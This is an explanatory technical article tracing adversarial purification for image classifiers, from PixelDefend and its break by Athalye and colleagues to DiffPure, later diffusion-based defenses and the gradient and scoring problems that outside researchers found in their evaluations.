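# Adversarial purification from PixelDefend to DiffPure and later diffusion defenses

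## PixelDefend: the idea of purifying an image, and how it was broken

Adversarial purification is a way to protect an image classifier against tampered inputs. A generative model trained on ordinary images cleans each image before it reaches the classifier, which stays unchanged. Yang Song and colleagues proposed the method in 2017 with PixelDefend. Other researchers broke PixelDefend within months, but researchers revived the idea a few years later with diffusion models, most prominently in DiffPure (2022).

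Adversarial examples are images that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The standard illustration, reprinted in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), is a photograph of a panda. The network GoogLeNet classified the original photograph correctly, but after faint noise was added, it classified the image as a gibbon with high confidence.

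To compare attacks, researchers fix a perturbation bound, the largest change the attacker may make. Colour values run from 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, the attacker may usually change each value by at most 8, which is 8/255 of the range, or about 0.031. This bound uses the l-infinity norm, which measures the size of a perturbation by the largest change to any single value. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. It depends on the attack used, so a weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

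Most attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value increases the error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full bound in the direction that increases the error. The basic iterative method (BIM), better known as projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient at each one and clipping the result to stay within the bound. These methods require the model's weights, and an attack by someone who has them is called a white-box attack. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense. The main rival to purification is adversarial training, which trains the classifier itself on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly.

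### Are adversarial images improbable images?

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) began with a hypothesis about why adversarial examples work. (Song went on to develop many of the foundations of score-based diffusion models.) Adversarial images look almost identical to real ones, but on this hypothesis they lie where the distribution behind the training data has low probability. The classifier was trained on almost no images from these regions, so its answers there are unreliable, as if it had been trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers. This would also explain why adversarial images made for one network often fool another, since networks trained on the same data would be unreliable in the same regions.

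Testing the hypothesis takes a model that can put a number on the probability of an image. Song and colleagues chose PixelCNN, which reads an image value by value, row by row, and predicts each value from those before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of the predictions:

$$p(X) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

PixelDefend trained its PixelCNN on clean images only, with no information about the classifier or the attacks. The paper then attacked a ResNet, a standard image network that classified 92% of clean test images correctly, in five ways at a bound of 8: with random noise, FGSM, BIM, and DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner (CW), which both look for the smallest change that fools the network. The changes were barely visible, but the PixelCNN typically gave adversarial images likelihoods several orders of magnitude below those of clean ones.

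To turn this into a test for a single suspicious image, the designers ranked its probability among those of the N training images. If T training images are no more probable than the new one, then

$$p\text{-value} = \frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. An input that outranks only 499 of them gets a p-value of 500/50,001, about 0.01, and probably did not come from the same source. For clean test images, the p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should if the PixelCNN has learned the distribution and not just memorised its training set. The p-values were uneven for every type of attacked image, most clearly for noise, FGSM and BIM, which make larger changes than the other two attacks.

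Random noise poses a problem for the hypothesis. At a bound of 8, it pushed 9,874 of 10,000 test images past a threshold of improbability that only 175 clean ones exceeded, yet the ResNet still classified 87.3% of the noisy images correctly. So improbability alone does not make a classifier fail. Song and colleagues replied that tolerance to noise is a bias many networks happen to share, and that one can build a classifier without it. Theirs copies the ResNet on probable images and answers at random on improbable ones, which would give it about 90.6% accuracy on clean images and 11.0% on noisy ones. This shows that such a classifier can exist, but not that improbability causes the ordinary ResNet to misclassify FGSM images.

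A second gap is that none of the five attacks was designed to keep the image probable. The measurements therefore cover only the adversarial examples that such attacks find, and others might lie elsewhere.

### Cleaning an image one value at a time

If tampering moves an image into improbable territory, a defender can try to move it back. PixelDefend looks for the most probable image X* in the neighbourhood of the input X:

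$$\max_{X^*} \; p(X^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert X^* - X \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{defend}}$$

The constant ε_defend limits how far the cleaning may move each colour value. If the limit is too low, the cleaning cannot bring the image back to where the classifier is reliable. A limit that is too high lets the cleaning change what the picture shows, and in the extreme every input turns into the same most probable image. For CIFAR-10, PixelDefend uses 16, twice the usual bound on the attacker.

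Solving this problem exactly would take too much computation, and L-BFGS-B, a gradient-based optimiser, did surprisingly badly at it. Song and colleagues ran the optimiser on ten attacked images, from 100 random starting points each, and most runs ended with an image less probable than the attacked one. PixelDefend therefore uses a greedy procedure.

Take a red value of 120. With ε_defend at 16, the permitted range runs from 104 to 136. From the values it has already cleaned, the PixelCNN computes a probability for each of the 256 possible values of this one, and PixelDefend writes in the most probable value between 104 and 136. If the PixelCNN's favourite overall is 150, that makes no difference, because 150 is out of range. The procedure then moves on to the next value, whose probabilities depend on what it has just written, and it never goes back to revise. (Near the ends of the colour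 scale the range simply stops: for a value of 5 it runs from 0 to 21.)

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the procedure makes 3,072 such choices in sequence. With caching, it processed 3.6 images a second on one graphics card. The purified images were more probable than the attacked ones but less probable than the clean originals.

Here are Song and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 results at a bound of 8, as percentages of images classified correctly. The last column gives the result under whichever attack did the most damage.

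| Classifier and defense | Clean | FGSM | BIM | CW | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, no defense | 92 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, adversarial training with FGSM | 91 | 91 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, adversarial training with BIM | 87 | 52 | 32 | 42 | 32 |
| ResNet with PixelDefend | 85 | 46 | 46 | 78 | 46 |
| ResNet, adversarial training with FGSM, adaptive PixelDefend | 90 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 70 |

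PixelDefend raised an ordinary ResNet's accuracy against the strongest attack from 0% to 46%, and an adversarially trained ResNet's to 70%. The best defense without PixelDefend reached 32%. PixelDefend lowered the ordinary ResNet's accuracy on clean images by seven percentage points.

The word "adaptive" in the last row refers to a variant that leaves an image unchanged if the PixelCNN already assigns it a high enough probability, not to adaptive attacks. The designers chose the cut-off with the set of possible attacks in mind and conceded that this variant is therefore not independent of the attack. This hardly affects the headline result, since plain PixelDefend did about as well on the same classifier.

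The attacker's knowledge matters much more. In these tests, "white-box" meant that the attacker knew the classifier's weights. The attacks targeted the classifier alone, and PixelDefend then cleaned up the resulting images. BIM ran for only ten steps. The 46% and 70% therefore measure how well PixelDefend undoes attacks that were designed without taking it into account.

The designers thought it would be hard to attack the purifier and classifier together, for three reasons. First, they had tried it by writing the purification out as a single differentiable network and running BIM through it. The network was so deep that the gradients vanished, and the attack returned the original images unchanged. Running it on 100 images took about ten hours. Second, L-BFGS-B had already had trouble with the PixelCNN's rugged landscape, which suggested that any gradient-based method would struggle. Third,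 they had trained the PixelCNN and the classifier separately, so changes that make an image more probable should have little to do with changes that make the classifier err, and a single change that does both should be difficult to find.

The first two reasons concern the search for adversarial examples, not whether they exist. Only the last is about the images themselves, and Song and colleagues offered no measurement to support it. They promised to release their code and invited others to attack it.

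### How the defense fell

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, including PixelDefend. They broke six completely and one partially, shortly after the acceptance decisions, as Wiyatno and colleagues note. The white-box attacker in the 2018 paper knows everything about the classifier and the defense except the outcome of any random draws the defense makes at test time.

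All seven of the broken defenses had relied on gradient masking. This is apparent robustness that arises because the attacker's gradients are missing, wrong or noisy, while the adversarial examples are still there for anyone with a better way of looking. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the design of the defense, and they trace it to three sources:

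- Shattered gradients come from operations without a usable derivative, such as rounding, or from numerical instability.
- Stochastic gradients come from defenses that use fresh random numbers on every run, so that a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. Derivatives multiply along the chain, and a factor of 0.99 at each of 3,072 steps would shrink a gradient to about four parts in a hundred trillion.

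PixelDefend caused vanishing gradients, which its designers had noticed and taken as a sign of strength. Athalye and colleagues treat them as a symptom to investigate, like an attack that fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image, or a one-step attack that does better than an iterative one.

Their way around the problem was not to differentiate the purifier at all. Write g for the purifier and f for the classifier, so that the defended system computes f(g(x)). By the chain rule its gradient is the gradient of f at the cleaned image, multiplied by the derivative of g, and the derivative of g is the part that vanishes. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real g forward and swaps in a simpler function only when computing the gradient. A purifier is supposed to change its input very little, so g(x) ≈ x, and the obvious simple function is the identity,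 whose derivative is 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker purifies the current image and computes which change to the *purified* image would increase the classifier's error. The attacker then makes that change to the unpurified image, clips the result to the bound, and repeats the process.

This works even though two functions can have nearly equal values and very different derivatives. For example, a defense that rounds every colour to the nearest multiple of 8 has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so its true gradient is useless to an attacker. But raising the input by 40 also raises the output by 40. Over any distance longer than one rounding step, the function behaves like the identity, and that overall slope matters much more than the flat stretches to an attacker who takes many steps. PixelDefend can't move any value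 by more than 16, so its output also roughly follows its input. Each step is still somewhat wrong, and BPDA usually needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients would. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps across their study.

The forward pass, however, has to use PixelDefend itself. The attack was completely ineffective when the simple function replaced PixelDefend in both the forward and backward passes. If the simple function is the identity, this amounts to attacking the classifier alone, as PixelDefend's designers had done in their own tests.

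For defenses that make random choices, Athalye and colleagues used a different tool, expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker computes the gradient over many random draws of the defense and follows the average, which points towards changes that do damage whatever the draw:

$$\nabla \, \mathbb{E}_{t}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\, \nabla f(t(x))$$

Here t is one random version of the defense's transformation. Against a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network, ten draws per step were enough to reduce accuracy to 0% at the usual bound. Another defense rescaled and padded each image at random. Its designers had dismissed an attack over all the random choices as computationally impossible, but EOT reduced the defense's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. PixelDefend contains no randomness, so BPDA was enough, but the later diffusion-based purifiers use randomness throughout.

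Against PixelDefend, the attack cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained classifier from 95% on clean images to 9% at a bound of 0.031. Random guessing among ten classes would score 10%, and Song and colleagues had reported 46%. The replication wasn't exact, because Athalye and colleagues used a different classifier and a newer version of the generative model, PixelCNN++, chosen because a trained copy was available. Neither difference seems likely to explain so large a gap.

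PixelDefend's designers argued that attacks on the whole system take too long. Athalye and colleagues reject this reasoning in general, because a defense is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

The remaining figure, 70%, came from combining PixelDefend with adversarial training. The classifier in that combination had trained on one-step FGSM examples. Athalye and colleagues instead tested PixelDefend in front of a stronger classifier, trained on PGD examples by the method of Madry and colleagues. By itself, this classifier kept 47% accuracy under their attacks, and it was one of only two defenses in the study whose claimed robustness they could not reduce. Adding PixelDefend did not make it more robust.

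### Would a perfect purifier have held?

The hypothesis could still be correct, and PixelDefend could have failed because it was a poor implementation. Its greedy search doesn't find the most probable image nearby, and its outputs remain less probable than real photographs. A purifier that returned every input to the distribution of natural images might have worked.

Athalye and colleagues also answered this with another of the nine defenses, Defense-GAN, by Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa. It applies nearly the same idea using a generative adversarial network, in which a generator G turns a vector of random numbers z into an image. To clean an input x, Defense-GAN searches for the z whose image G(z) is closest to x and passes that image to the classifier, so the classifier only receives images made by the generator. Samangouei and colleagues argued for its security on MNIST, a set of small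 grey handwritten digits and a much easier problem than CIFAR-10. In their own white-box test, an attack with no limit on distortion succeeded on at most 30% of images, which is again a sign of masked gradients.

Instead of perturbing the input, Athalye and colleagues searched directly over z, for a generated image close to the original that the classifier gets wrong:

$$\min_z \; \lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

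The first term keeps the image near x, the second pushes it towards misclassification, and c sets the balance. Gradients pass through the generator only once, so they don't vanish. The search succeeded every time, in under a minute per image. On average, the changes it needed were only about 1.5 times as large as those that fool an unprotected classifier. Ilyas and colleagues had independently built almost the same defense and found it vulnerable to this attack too.

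An image found in this way is already one of the generator's outputs, so a perfect projection onto those outputs would return it unchanged, and the classifier would get it wrong. The real Defense-GAN resisted these images because its search for z is imprecise and moves them elsewhere. BPDA succeeded against the real system only 45% of the time, so the imprecise projection was harder to beat than a perfect one would have been. The experiment shows that a classifier can be fooled even when a generative model produced all its inputs. It doesn't prove that adversarial examples are probable under the true distribution of digits, because a generator can also produce images that are not very natural.

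## Purifiers built on score and diffusion models, and their designers' tests

PixelDefend's generative model could compute how probable an image is, but finding a more probable image nearby took a slow search. Later purifiers use models that give the direction of improvement outright. This direction is the score, the gradient of the log-probability of the data:

$$s(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

The score has one entry for every colour value. Each entry gives the direction and strength of the change that would make the image more probable.

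Yang Song co-developed the models behind the next two purifiers but is not an author of either. In 2019 Song and Stefano Ermon introduced a type of score network. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) turned it into a purifier in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*. In 2021 Song and other colleagues described diffusion models using stochastic differential equations, which represent gradual change with a random part. DiffPure uses those equations, and on CIFAR-10 it also uses a model that Song's group had already trained.

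### Adding noise, then following the score

Nobody knows the true probability p(x) of a photograph, so a network can't learn the score by copying it from examples. It learns to remove noise instead. Training adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a clean image x, which gives a noisy image x̃, and then adjusts the network to make this error small:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{x} + \sigma^2 s_\theta(\tilde{x}) - x \rVert^2$$

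A network that does this well has learned the score of the noisy images, which is nearly the score of the clean images when σ is small. Song and Ermon trained one network on many noise levels.

Removing noise is close to what a purifier has to do anyway. Earlier purifiers had used energy-based models, which assign each image an unnormalised probability, and typically needed over 1,000 steps of a random walk to clean one image. Yoon and colleagues' purifier adds noise once and then takes a few steps along the score, with no further randomness:

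$$x_0 = x' + \varepsilon, \qquad x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha_{t-1}\, s_\theta(x_{t-1})$$

Here x′ is the incoming image and ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, eight times the usual bound on the attacker's perturbation. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation, and it also makes the image resemble the noisy images used to train the network. The purifier chooses each step size α so that the score shrinks by about 5%, and it stops when the score is close to zero. It repeats the procedure ten times with fresh noise and averages the classifier's outputs.

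Purification lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 95.80% to 86.14%. Under BPDA combined with EOT, with 15 random draws per step, the system's accuracy was 70.01%, compared with 9% for PixelDefend under BPDA. The best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison scored 64.08%.

Yoon and colleagues also tested a version without the noise. Its accuracy was even higher under BPDA, at 76.87%, but the SPSA attack cut it to 47.6%. SPSA doesn't use the model's gradients. It estimates the slope from the system's outputs on many randomly shifted copies of an image (1,280 in this test). SPSA did much more damage than BPDA despite having less information, which is a sign of masked gradients. With the noise, accuracy under SPSA was 80.80%, and BPDA was again the stronger attack. This is somewhat reassuring, but random outputs also make it harder for SPSA to estimate a slope.

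### DiffPure step by step

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure. A 2026 survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, calls it the canonical diffusion-based defense for images. A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it. DiffPure starts partway through this process and uses an existing diffusion model and classifier without retraining either.

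The first step adds noise to the incoming image x_a, up to a chosen diffusion time t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (nothing but noise):

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}$$

The function β sets how fast noise is added. It usually rises linearly from 0.1 at time 0 to 20 at time 1. For CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses t* = 0.1, where the integral is 0.1095, so α is about 0.90. This reduces the image's contrast to 95% of the original and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. These models represent colours on a scale from −1 to 1, so a perturbation of 8/255 becomes about 0.063, or 0.059 after the contrast reduction. The noise in each colour value is therefore about five times as large as the perturbation.

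The second step runs the diffusion process backwards from t* to 0:

$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,[\,x + 2 s_\theta(x,t)\,]\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w}$$

Time runs backwards here, so dt is negative. Each small step restores a little contrast, moves the image along the score for the current noise level, and adds a little fresh noise (the last term). With a step size of 0.001, DiffPure takes 100 such steps, and the classifier then labels the result. Unlike DiffPure, Yoon and colleagues' purifier adds all its noise at the start.

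t* must be large enough that the added noise removes the perturbation, but if it is too large, the model may return a realistic image of something else.

### What the two theorems cover

The first of DiffPure's two theorems uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It states that the divergence between the distributions of clean and adversarial images can only fall as noise is added to both. Nie and colleagues conclude that the noise washes out the perturbations.

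The theorem holds for practically any two distributions, so photographs of cats and photographs of dogs also grow more alike under noise. It doesn't establish how much difference remains at t* = 0.1. Even a perfect match between distributions would not protect individual images. If an attack made the purifier turn every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat, a collection with equal numbers of both could keep exactly the same distribution, but every label would be wrong. An attacker who optimizes one image against the purifier is looking for this kind of failure.

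The figure of "five times the perturbation" also overstates how well the noise hides the attack, because the noise is random in each of the 3,072 colour values, whereas the attacker coordinates the perturbation across all of them. If every value moves by the full bound, the perturbation has a total length of about 3.3 after shrinking. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32 in the direction of the perturbation, so the attack shifts the noised image by about ten standard deviations. Noise alone does not hide a shift of that size, so the defense depends on what the diffusion model does with the noised image afterwards.

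The second theorem limits how far the purified image can end up from the clean original x. With high probability,

$$\lVert \hat{x}(0) - x \rVert \le \lVert \epsilon_a \rVert + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma C_s, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds$$

The first term is the length of the perturbation. The other two grow with t*, so more noise loosens the bound. C_δ depends on the number of colour values and the chosen probability, and C_s on the largest score the network can output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *ADBM* that the bound is never smaller than the perturbation itself, so it cannot show that purification brings an image closer to the original. Evidence that purification helps has to come from experiments. The bound is tightest at t* = 0, where DiffPure does nothing. For a CIFAR-10 image at t* = 0.1, the middle term alone is about 27, nearly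 eight times the length of the largest permitted perturbation.

### Testing through the whole purifier

Athalye and colleagues had shown why an attack must take the purifier into account. Ordinary differentiation through DiffPure needed too much memory, because it stores the intermediate results of every step and DiffPure makes 100 passes through a large network. Designers of earlier purifiers had fallen back on approximate gradients or on attacks without gradients.

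Nie and colleagues computed the gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation. The solver starts from the purified image and runs from time 0 to t*, reconstructing the intermediate images along the way, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps. The gradient is exact only if the solver's numerical errors are negligible. They tested this on a one-dimensional example with a known answer, where the error shrank with the step size. They also found that making the step ten times smaller hardly changed DiffPure's robust accuracy. Neither check compared the image model's gradient with an exact one.

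Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that needs little manual tuning. They ran both its version for deterministic defenses and its version for random ones, averaging gradients over 20 random draws, and reported the lower accuracy. At t* = 0.1, one averaged gradient takes 20 purifications of 100 steps each, or 2,000 forward passes through the diffusion network. Because this takes so much compute, they attacked a fixed random sample of 512 test images.

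The table compares DiffPure with the best classifier of the same type that was adversarially trained without extra data. The l2 norm in the second row measures the overall length of a perturbation.

| Data and bound | Classifier | Adversarial training (%) | DiffPure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 65.24 | 70.64 |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.32 | 78.58 |
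| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 37.89 | 40.93 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 39.25 | 44.39 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | DeiT-S | 35.50 | 43.18 |

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and DeiT-S is a small transformer. DiffPure led clearly under the l-infinity bound and was level with adversarial training under the l2 bound. With only 512 test images, random sampling gives each figure a standard error of about two percentage points. Nie and colleagues' margin of ±0.39 on their 70.64% doesn't include this error, because they used the same images throughout. Most of the rival classifiers were tested on those images too, so the comparison is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

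The larger claim for DiffPure is that it can defend against unforeseen attacks. Adversarial training tends to protect mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against three kinds of perturbation on CIFAR-10, including StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of recolouring them. They took the other defenses' figures from earlier papers.

| Defense (ResNet-50) | l-infinity, 8/255 (%) | l2, 1.0 (%) | StAdv (%) |
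|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on l-infinity | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial training on l2 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 |
| DiffPure | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

Perceptual adversarial training is the fairest comparison for DiffPure because it was designed for unforeseen attacks. DiffPure beat it by a wide margin on the first two attacks and by a smaller margin on StAdv. A plausible reason is that DiffPure is trained without reference to any attack.

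Every diffusion model also has a deterministic reverse process, which adds no fresh noise but in theory yields the same distribution of images. When Nie and colleagues used this process in an ablation, accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, while robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They attribute the fall to the loss of randomness. The experiment cannot show whether the fresh noise helps to clean the image or only makes the attacker's gradients less useful. Some noise is still needed at some stage, because a process that is deterministic in both directions would return the input exactly, perturbation included, as Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023) observe in *Purify++*.

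Nie and colleagues concede that DiffPure is slow. On one graphics card, a CIFAR-10 image took 10.56 seconds instead of 0.055. They also concede that it can't defend against colour corruptions, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

### Later designs

Later designers have mostly tried to remove more of the perturbation while doing less damage to the image. GDMP, from *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), purifies several times in a row and pulls the image towards the input at each reverse step to preserve its content. It kept about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who had access to the classifier but not the purifier. Without the pull it kept 88.74%, so guidance added little in this test. Lee and Kim (2023) note in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that the original evaluation relied on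 BPDA for attacks that take the purifier into account. If the input is adversarial, the pull may also bring the perturbation back.

ADBM retrains the diffusion model to go directly from noised adversarial images to clean ones. Li and colleagues make the training perturbations by attacking the classifier, so the purifier is no longer independent of the classifier and attack. They tested it with PGD through the full purifier, using 200 steps and 20 random draws per step. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under this attack was 47.7% for ADBM and 42.2% for DiffPure, both with a shortened, deterministic reverse process. The best adversarially trained classifier in their comparison had 70.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 8.48% when the attacker switched to the l1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes. ADBM had 49.6% accuracy under l1 attacks.

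NADD, by Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), adds far more noise than DiffPure. To preserve the subject, it pulls the image towards a random point in a ring close around the input, but not towards the input itself. The pull stops before the reverse process ends. When Nguyen and colleagues let it continue to the end, the model rebuilt the perturbation and robust accuracy fell almost to zero. On ImageNet, NADD's robust accuracy was 44.23% under AutoAttack at a bound of 4/255, and it took about a second per image. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 71.09% under AutoAttack and 59.52% under PGD with EOT, compared with 63.38% and 66.01% for an adversarially trained classifier of the same type. NADD is therefore more robust under AutoAttack, but less robust if each defense is judged by its lower score. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which presents another new purifier, also warns that AutoAttack tends to overestimate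 the robustness of diffusion defenses. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to NADD's mechanisms to future work.

PurSAMERE, by Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), removes the randomness from purification. It searches near the input for an image that the score model reconstructs well after noising, favoring points where small shifts make little difference. The noise samples are fixed, and the attacker knows them. The classifier is also trained on purified images rather than used off the shelf. On CIFAR-10, the system kept 69.08% accuracy under 20 steps of BPDA, and 67.9% under 200 steps on 1,000 images. In both tests, BPDA treated the purifier as the identity when computing gradients. Yoon and colleagues' noise-free purifier also looked strong under that attack, but it proved vulnerable to SPSA.

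### How far a designer's own test can go

Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure in several ways with the same classifier, bound and diffusion time:

| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the classifier alone | 89.58 |
| Square Attack (random search, no gradients) | 85.42 |
| BPDA with EOT | 81.40 |
| AutoAttack through the purifier | 70.64 |

The defense is the same in every row. A designer who had stopped at the third row would have reported 81% and could not have detected the error from that result. Any such figure is therefore only an upper limit on the defense's robustness.

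Nie and colleagues take the Square Attack result as direct evidence that DiffPure is insensitive to gradient masking. The result does rule out gradients so poor that a search without gradients works better, which was the problem with Yoon and colleagues' noise-free version, but DiffPure's gradients could still be inaccurate. In a few cases, the AutoAttack version meant for deterministic defenses did more damage than the version meant for randomized ones, which might have prompted more suspicion.

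Designers' tests are more reliable on other points. Accuracy on clean images and running time do not depend on an adversary's skill, and a successful attack proves a weakness whoever carries it out. Comparisons between two versions of a defense fall in between, since one version may only be harder to attack with the method used. It was unclear whether the adjoint method had given the attacker accurate enough gradients when DiffPure's robust accuracy was measured at 70.64%. Later attacks with more accurate gradients reduced the figure to below 50%.

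## Attacks by outside researchers

Outside researchers found that early tests of diffusion purifiers used poor gradients in the attacks and too few random draws in the scoring. With correct gradients, DiffPure's accuracy depends heavily on how one scores an image that is classified correctly after some purification runs but not others.

### Better gradients

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim looked for a replacement for the adjoint method used to measure DiffPure's original 70.64% robust accuracy. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they saved memory by backpropagating through a 20-step version of the purifier, which they call a surrogate process. They then tested the resulting adversarial images on the real purifier.

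With PGD and 20 random draws per step, DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used surrogate gradients. Cruder surrogates made weaker attacks: ten steps left 50.12%, and four steps left 62.93%. Lee and Kim also tested a deterministic version of the purifier with only ten steps, which is short enough for exact backpropagation. It kept 70.47% under adjoint gradients and 35.96% under exact ones, so the adjoint gradients were clearly at fault. (Nie and colleagues had measured 39.86% for their own deterministic version with the adjoint method, so its errors seem to depend heavily on the set-up.)

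With surrogate gradients, DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD. The drop from 70.64% to 46.84% therefore reflects both a better gradient and a different attack.

BPDA, which had broken PixelDefend, worked poorly against diffusion purifiers. PixelDefend's output stayed close to its input, but a diffusion purifier adds noise to the image and then reconstructs it, preserving mainly broad shapes and colours. BPDA assumes that every change to the input passes through the purifier intact, so the attacker adds fine patterns that the purifier removes. The full gradient includes the purifier's derivative, which is small for those patterns. To test the derivative's effect, Wang, Fu and colleagues left it out of their attack in *DiffHammer* (2024), and DiffPure's average accuracy under attack rose by 27 points.

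Lee and Kim's results show how much BPDA missed. All are for CIFAR-10 at the usual bound, with 512 images and the WideResNet-28-10 classifier.

| Purifier | BPDA (%) | Surrogate or full gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues' purifier | 66.91 | 33.48 |
| DiffPure | 81.45 | 46.84 |
| GDMP without its pull towards the input | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| GDMP, pull based on squared error | 75.59 | 24.06 |
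| GDMP, pull based on structural similarity | 74.02 | 6.88 |
| Lee and Kim's own eight-stage purifier | 88.40 | 55.82 |

The three versions of GDMP look equally robust under BPDA, but attacks with more accurate gradients show that guiding purification toward the input image preserves the perturbation. The version with the highest accuracy on clean images (93.75%) was the least robust to these attacks.

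*DiffAttack* (2023), by Mintong Kang, Dawn Song and Bo Li, reached a similar figure for DiffPure, 46.88%, by adding a second objective. Besides making the classifier err, the attack pushes the intermediate images off the path they should follow during denoising. Its tests showed that too little noise also helps the attacker by making the gradients easier to compute.

### Exact gradients, and how code gets them wrong

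Checkpointing reduces the memory needed to compute the full gradient. The forward run saves only the image after each step. The backward run then recomputes one step at a time from its saved image, differentiates it, and discards the intermediate values. This roughly doubles the running time, but memory use hardly grows with the number of steps. The gradient is exact only if each recomputed step matches the original.

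Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024; NeurIPS 2025) found in *DiffBreak* that earlier code often failed to reproduce the original purification run when computing gradients. Checkpointing code repeats parts of that run, but it tends to store time in a slightly different number format from a widely used solver library, so the two runs can call the diffusion network at slightly different times. On a CIFAR-10 image with DiffPure's usual settings, the resulting error was as large as the gradient itself. DiffHammer's code saved images from a run with small steps, then computed derivatives as if the steps had been twice as large. For guided purifiers such as GDMP, which pull the image toward the input at every step, earlier attacks also ignored the input's effect on the gradient through that pull.

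The number of random draws affects the gradient too. Nie and colleagues had found that DiffPure's accuracy under attack stopped falling once they averaged five draws per step, which suggested that the 20 they used were enough. Kassis and colleagues measured the gradient's random variation on one image and found that it kept shrinking up to about 64 draws. Averaging reduces random variation but can't correct a systematic error, so the fact that accuracy stopped falling at five draws was not evidence that the adjoint gradients were accurate.

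### One image, many purifications

Because DiffPure is random, the same attacked image may fool the classifier on one attempt and not on the next. Most early tests purified the final image only once. Wang and colleagues point out that someone trying to get past a login check can submit the image again. They therefore use worst-of-N accuracy, which counts an image as lost if the classifier mislabels any of N purified copies, usually with N = 10. To defend against resubmission, Kassis and colleagues propose purifying the image several times and taking the most common label, which is scored by majority-vote accuracy.

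The rules can give very different results for the same image. Suppose a single purification fails, leaving the image misclassified, 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten purifications fails is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, while six or more fail only about once in 7,000 trials. If a single purification instead fails 60% of the time, six or more of ten fail in 63% of trials, so voting doesn't help with images that are misclassified most of the time.

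Worst-of-10 accuracy is low even without an attack. On clean images, Wang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 90.98% for DiffPure but a worst-of-10 accuracy of 76.56%. Part of the loss in worst-of-10 accuracy under attack therefore comes from errors that DiffPure also makes on clean images.

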